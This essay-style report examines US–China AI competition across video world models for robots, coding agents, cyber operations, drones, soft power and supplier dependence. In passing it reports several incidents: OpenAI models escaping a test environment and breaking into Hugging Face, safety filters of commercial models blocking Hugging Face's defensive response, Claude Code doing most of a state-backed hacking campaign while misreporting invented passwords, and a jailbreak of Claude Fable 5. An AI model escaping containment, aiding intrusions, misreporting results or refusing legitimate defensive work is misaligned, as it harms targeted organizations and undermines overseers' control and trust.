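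A robot that can predict the next few seconds can use that prediction to choose its movements, and video generators already predict how scenes continue. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned a video generator into a robot controller called DreamZero. They work at the American chipmaker Nvidia but started from Wan2.1, an open-weight video model from Alibaba, and used a two-armed robot from the Chinese company AgiBot.

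DreamZero predicts future pictures *o* and movements *a* together, given the instruction *c* and what the robot has seen and felt so far, *h*:

$$p(o,a\mid h,c)=p(o\mid h,c)\;p(a\mid h,o)$$

The term *p*(*o* | *h*, *c*) is ordinary video prediction, which Wan2.1 had already learned from many clips. The term *p*(*a* | *h*, *o*) is the probability of the movements that would produce what the predicted video shows. Ye and colleagues taught the model to predict these movements with about 500 hours of recordings in which people operated the robot by remote control.

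They then tested it in places and with objects it had not seen in training. On familiar kinds of tasks, DreamZero got 62.2% of the way to completion on average, compared with 27.4% for the best controller based on a model of text and still pictures. On ten new tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it got 39.5% of the way, compared with 16.3%. Most failures began with a wrong video, which the robot then followed accurately. A version based on a smaller video model did less than half as well on easy tasks. In this experiment, better video prediction led to better robot control.

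With a different robot arm, DreamZero got 49% of the way through new tasks on average but completed only 22.5% of them. It was also too slow at first, taking 5.7 seconds to plan each short series of movements. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, partly by using Nvidia's GB200 chips, which American companies can't sell to China. A country could therefore lead in video models but lack the chips to run the best robots built on them.

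A video that looks good to people may also be a poor guide for a robot. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 world models and combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with people's ratings but only 0.36 with success at planning a robot's movements, so it accounts for about 13% of the differences in planning success. However, the study tested only six of the models as planners, so the true correlation with planning success could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9.

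People gave Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 the highest ratings, but each scored only about 0.12 for the accuracy of the robot arm's path, while CtrlWorld, a model made for robots, scored 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to commercial models, since Shang and colleagues gave extra training on robot data only to models whose training code was available. Another plausible reason for the gap is that a viewer may not notice a gripper closing a centimeter too far to the left, even though a robot that copies the movement will drop the cup. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a video model is useful to robots only if it predicts the consequences of actions correctly.

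Google has used its video generator for a less demanding job, testing robot control software before trying it on real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings and had it generate videos predicting how each of eight controllers would perform on five tasks. In more than 1,600 real trials, the controllers ranked in the order Veo had predicted, but they succeeded more often than in the generated videos. Such a simulator can help a developer pick the best of several controllers, but it can't establish how often that controller will fail in real use.

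Similarly, in February 2026 Waymo introduced a driving simulator based on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser measurements of events too rare to record, such as an elephant on the road. Waymo showed examples but did not publish how much safer the simulations had made its cars.

China's strength in video could therefore help its robot and car makers, but American companies also have good video models and can download Chinese ones. Developers may also not need video generation. *ImageWAM* (2026) proposes using an image-editing model instead, because predicting every frame takes a lot of computing and means predicting details that don't affect the robot's movements. *ZimaBlue* (2026) notes that waiting for a generated video can slow a robot's reactions.

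### From coding agents to research and cyber operations

Coding skill carries over to AI research more directly, because researchers test most of their ideas by writing programs. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each new version, and builds on the best ones. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

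A 1% saving on a three-month training run is less than a day, and AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score each attempt. It can't decide which research question is worth asking. Companies may also misjudge how much agents help them. In early 2025 the research organization METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Agents are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is a reason to run more trials like this one.

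Better agents don't remove the need for chips, either. A laboratory's chip supply limits how many experiments it can run, however quickly an agent writes the code. According to Goujon and colleagues, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that a shortage of compute had caused China's gaps in talent and applications as well as in models.

The clearest connection to national security is in cyber operations. Looking for a weakness in a program resembles debugging, because in both cases an agent reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and runs it to find out. Goujon and colleagues write that Anthropic did not deliberately train its Mythos model on cybersecurity data, and that its ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses came from general improvement. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version on a simulated 32-step break-in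 to a company network. The model completed every step in three of ten attempts. But the simulation had no security staff trying to stop it, so the result applies best to poorly defended networks.

The same skill helps defenders. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 weaknesses that the organizers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. The systems combined language models with older testing tools, so the models account for only part of the result.

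A country's rivals can also use its coding agents, so they don't need their own to attempt a cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, with the agent doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that it had made up.

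### Who holds what

Video and coding are small parts of the AI industry, which also needs minerals, electricity, chips and devices. Goujon and colleagues converted market shares at each level of the industry into scores from 0 to 4. They define "partners" as the G7 countries other than the United States, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Level of the AI industry | United States | Partners | China |
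|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Network equipment | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

China leads in devices (phones, computers, drones and industrial robots), and the United States leads in applications. Each country's households and firms buy a lot of the products it leads in, so the table fits the demand explanation reasonably well. The table also shows how much the US position in chips depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could disagree with the US government.

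The scores measure sales and use more than technical skill. China's 2.7 for models is slightly above the American score because people often download its cheap open-weight models. In 2025, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 31%. But on Epoch AI's general index, Chinese models have been three to fourteen months behind American ones since 2023.

Which country's specialties look stronger depends on what one thinks decides a competition for power and security. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on wide use, cheap models and machines. A specialty in coding or video could contribute to either strategy.

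### Money for stronger general models

Customers who pay for a coding agent also help pay for the general model behind it, and that model can be useful to an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory. American developers have about ten times the revenue of the leading Chinese developers, and they can use it to buy better chips. Chinese companies' income from video does less to support large general models, because the companies have trouble getting the chips for them.

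Developers can also get the money from investors, however. Luong names xAI's Grok 4 as the model with the most training compute in 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about 33 times as many as Alibaba's largest. xAI had little revenue at the time and relied on investors. Chinese developers also stayed within about a year of American models with far less compute and money. Revenue from coding probably helps the United States keep its lead, but it seems to add only months to it.

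### Drones in Ukraine

Consumer products can become important in war, as drones have. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers have used DJI's camera drones to find targets since 2022, and both armies attack with small drones made largely from the same kinds of parts as hobbyists' racing drones. Ukraine's defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million of these attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025 for about $2.6 billion, or less than $600 each. The drones are this cheap because factories, mostly in China, mass-produce motors, cameras and batteries for consumers.

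Jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link to such drones just before impact, but a drone with AI that recognizes its target can fly the last stretch alone. Kateryna Bondar of the research organization CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Pentagon paid about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine from the company Auterion, or roughly $1,500 each. At a success rate of 15%, a $580 drone costs about $3,900 per hit. Adding the kit more than triples the price of each drone, but at a success rate of 75% the cost per hit falls to about $2,800.

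DJI's success did not give China control over who used the company's drones in war. DJI stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through other dealers. Ukraine became one of the world's most skilled users of small drones without having a leading consumer drone maker. Its soldiers and engineers learned from the war, and foreign suppliers provided many of the parts.

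Supplying parts gives China power over the companies that need them. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and for months gave customers only one battery per drone. This kind of pressure depends on factories, so leading in software wouldn't necessarily give a country similar power.

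### What the world watches

Soft power is the ability to influence others by attracting them rather than by threatening or paying them. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) argues that Hollywood gave the United States a great deal of soft power, and that Chinese video generators threaten this advantage. Video reaches people who can't read, and young people everywhere watch short clips. If filmmakers in Lagos or Jakarta can make a convincing war film for a few hundred dollars, they no longer need a Hollywood studio's money. The essay points out that many may choose Chinese tools, since American companies don't offer their models in every country.

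But the company that makes a tool usually doesn't choose the stories people tell with it. Japanese companies made most of the world's cameras for decades, but Japan had little say over what people filmed. According to the essay, stories from many countries will compete with American ones, so Hollywood could lose influence without China gaining it. Chinese short-drama companies also adapt to foreign tastes. ReelShort, an app in which 中文在线 owns a large stake, became popular in the United States with American actors and stories about billionaires and werewolves.

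Unlike a camera maker, the maker of a video generator can block certain scenes. If a Chinese model blocks scenes of the 1989 protests on Tiananmen Square, films about them become slightly harder to produce, wherever the filmmaker lives. A determined filmmaker can get around this because several good generators are available, including American ones and open-weight ones that users can modify. Such blocking would matter more if one country's tools became the only practical choice.

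The apps that select which videos people see probably have more influence than the tools used to make them. China does not dominate these apps either. Goujon and colleagues put American social media, led by Meta, at about 4.5 billion monthly users and TikTok at 2.2 billion. Asia Society shows that Chinese video models rank high and that people like them, but offers no evidence that a video generator's country of origin has changed anyone's opinion of China or the United States.

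### Countries that depend on a supplier

A government or bank that relies on a foreign model can lose access to it without warning. This happened in 2026 to users of Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Days after its release, someone found a way around the safeguards, and export controls forced Anthropic to shut it down for everyone. Goujon and colleagues report that the shutdown increased other countries' interest in models they can run themselves.

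Chinese open-weight models benefit from that interest because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded. Hugging Face discovered another advantage in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. The company first tried to use commercial American models to respond, but their safety filters blocked its requests. It then contained the attack with Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own computers.

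Countries can keep using open-weight models they already have, which makes the models safe to rely on but limits their maker's power. China can't threaten to take GLM 5.2 away from a country that already has it, though it could withhold later versions. Customers of closed models can usually switch to another model. Goujon and colleagues note that this is much easier than replacing hardware, and that many companies already use several models at once. A country that cuts off its customers may frighten them briefly but then lose them to other suppliers.

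Physical supplies are harder to replace. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and the bank Morgan Stanley estimates that Tesla's Optimus robot would cost $131,000 without Chinese parts, compared with $46,000 with them. But Chinese factories also depend on foreign buyers. Goujon and colleagues expect that China will gain much from AI, beyond the models themselves, only if other countries let its products in. They recommend that the United States and its partners combine their markets to support suppliers outside China.

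### One strong sector or wide adoption

Luong sees China's open models and its factories as strengthening each other. Cheap models let manufacturers use AI for small jobs, and those jobs produce data that isn't available on the internet. Developers can use the data to improve the models, which makes them useful in more factories. At one Guangdong factory, cameras and AI improved quality inspection, reduced repairs by 20%, and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Small models are enough for such work, so American limits on advanced chips do little to stop it.

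AI tools from the short-video business could also help factories. Late in 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was one ByteDance had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen to write descriptions of video clips. Robot developers can use such descriptions too, because they need to label recordings of people and machines at work.

Saving $140,000 in one factory doesn't show that the whole cycle works, because the data would also have to reach model developers, and Luong acknowledges that it often doesn't. China's rules on personal data limit sharing between companies, and one of Zhipu's founders has complained that good data is scattered. Chinese developers also can't keep the benefits of open models to themselves, as Nvidia's use of Alibaba's video model shows.

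The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that leading a single sector makes a country powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, when ordinary firms throughout the economy learn to use it. Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained many more mechanical engineers and spread machine production more widely. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where more industries learned to use computers.

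Japan's experience is a reason not to expect too much from Chinese video generators, or from American coding agents unless hospitals, builders and local governments use them to work better. Ding's argument also implies that a model's nationality matters less, since a country can become more productive with foreign AI as long as it keeps access to it. China's weak software market is a disadvantage on this view, but its push to put AI into factories could partly make up for it.

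Ding's examples are about economic growth over decades, though, and some kinds of security depend on very few people. During the Second World War, a few thousand codebreakers gave Britain a great advantage without changing how ordinary British firms worked. A small group with the best cyber model might likewise matter long before most companies have learned to use AI.

### Leads that last only months

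Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations take years or decades to make good use of new AI methods. If so, being a few months ahead has little strategic value. A lead is useful only for the time that remains after a country has put the better technology to work:

$$T=\max(0,\;L-D)$$

where *L* is the length of the lead and *D* the time it takes to apply the technology. Suppose a country is six months ahead. If its army needs two years to test and buy a new guidance system, the rival has caught up long before the system is ready. The lead in video generation lasted about as long, and film studios and robot makers also need time to change how they work.

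Searching for weaknesses in software takes days or weeks, so a country with the same six-month lead would have more than five months left to use what it found. JPMorganChase warns that models like Mythos could widen the gap between countries overnight. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, calls China's position "one-way transparency," because Americans can find weaknesses in Chinese systems that China can't yet see. But much of the world uses the same open-source software, so when Anthropic reports a weakness and the maintainers fix it, Chinese users can install the fix too.

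Short leads also become a lasting advantage if the same country keeps renewing them. By Epoch AI's index, every model that advanced the frontier between 2023 and the summer of 2026 was American. Rivals matched each one within about a year, but by then the United States had a better model, so its intelligence agencies could always have access to the best tools. No country has held a continuous lead like this in video generation.

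Coding agents could make a short lead grow if they speed up the research behind the next model. If agents let an American laboratory do 12 months of research in 10, the laboratory would gain about 2.4 months a year on a competitor without them. But Chinese developers have had agents only slightly behind the American ones, so the gain would be much smaller. The gap would widen faster if American companies kept their best agents for their own research instead of selling them.
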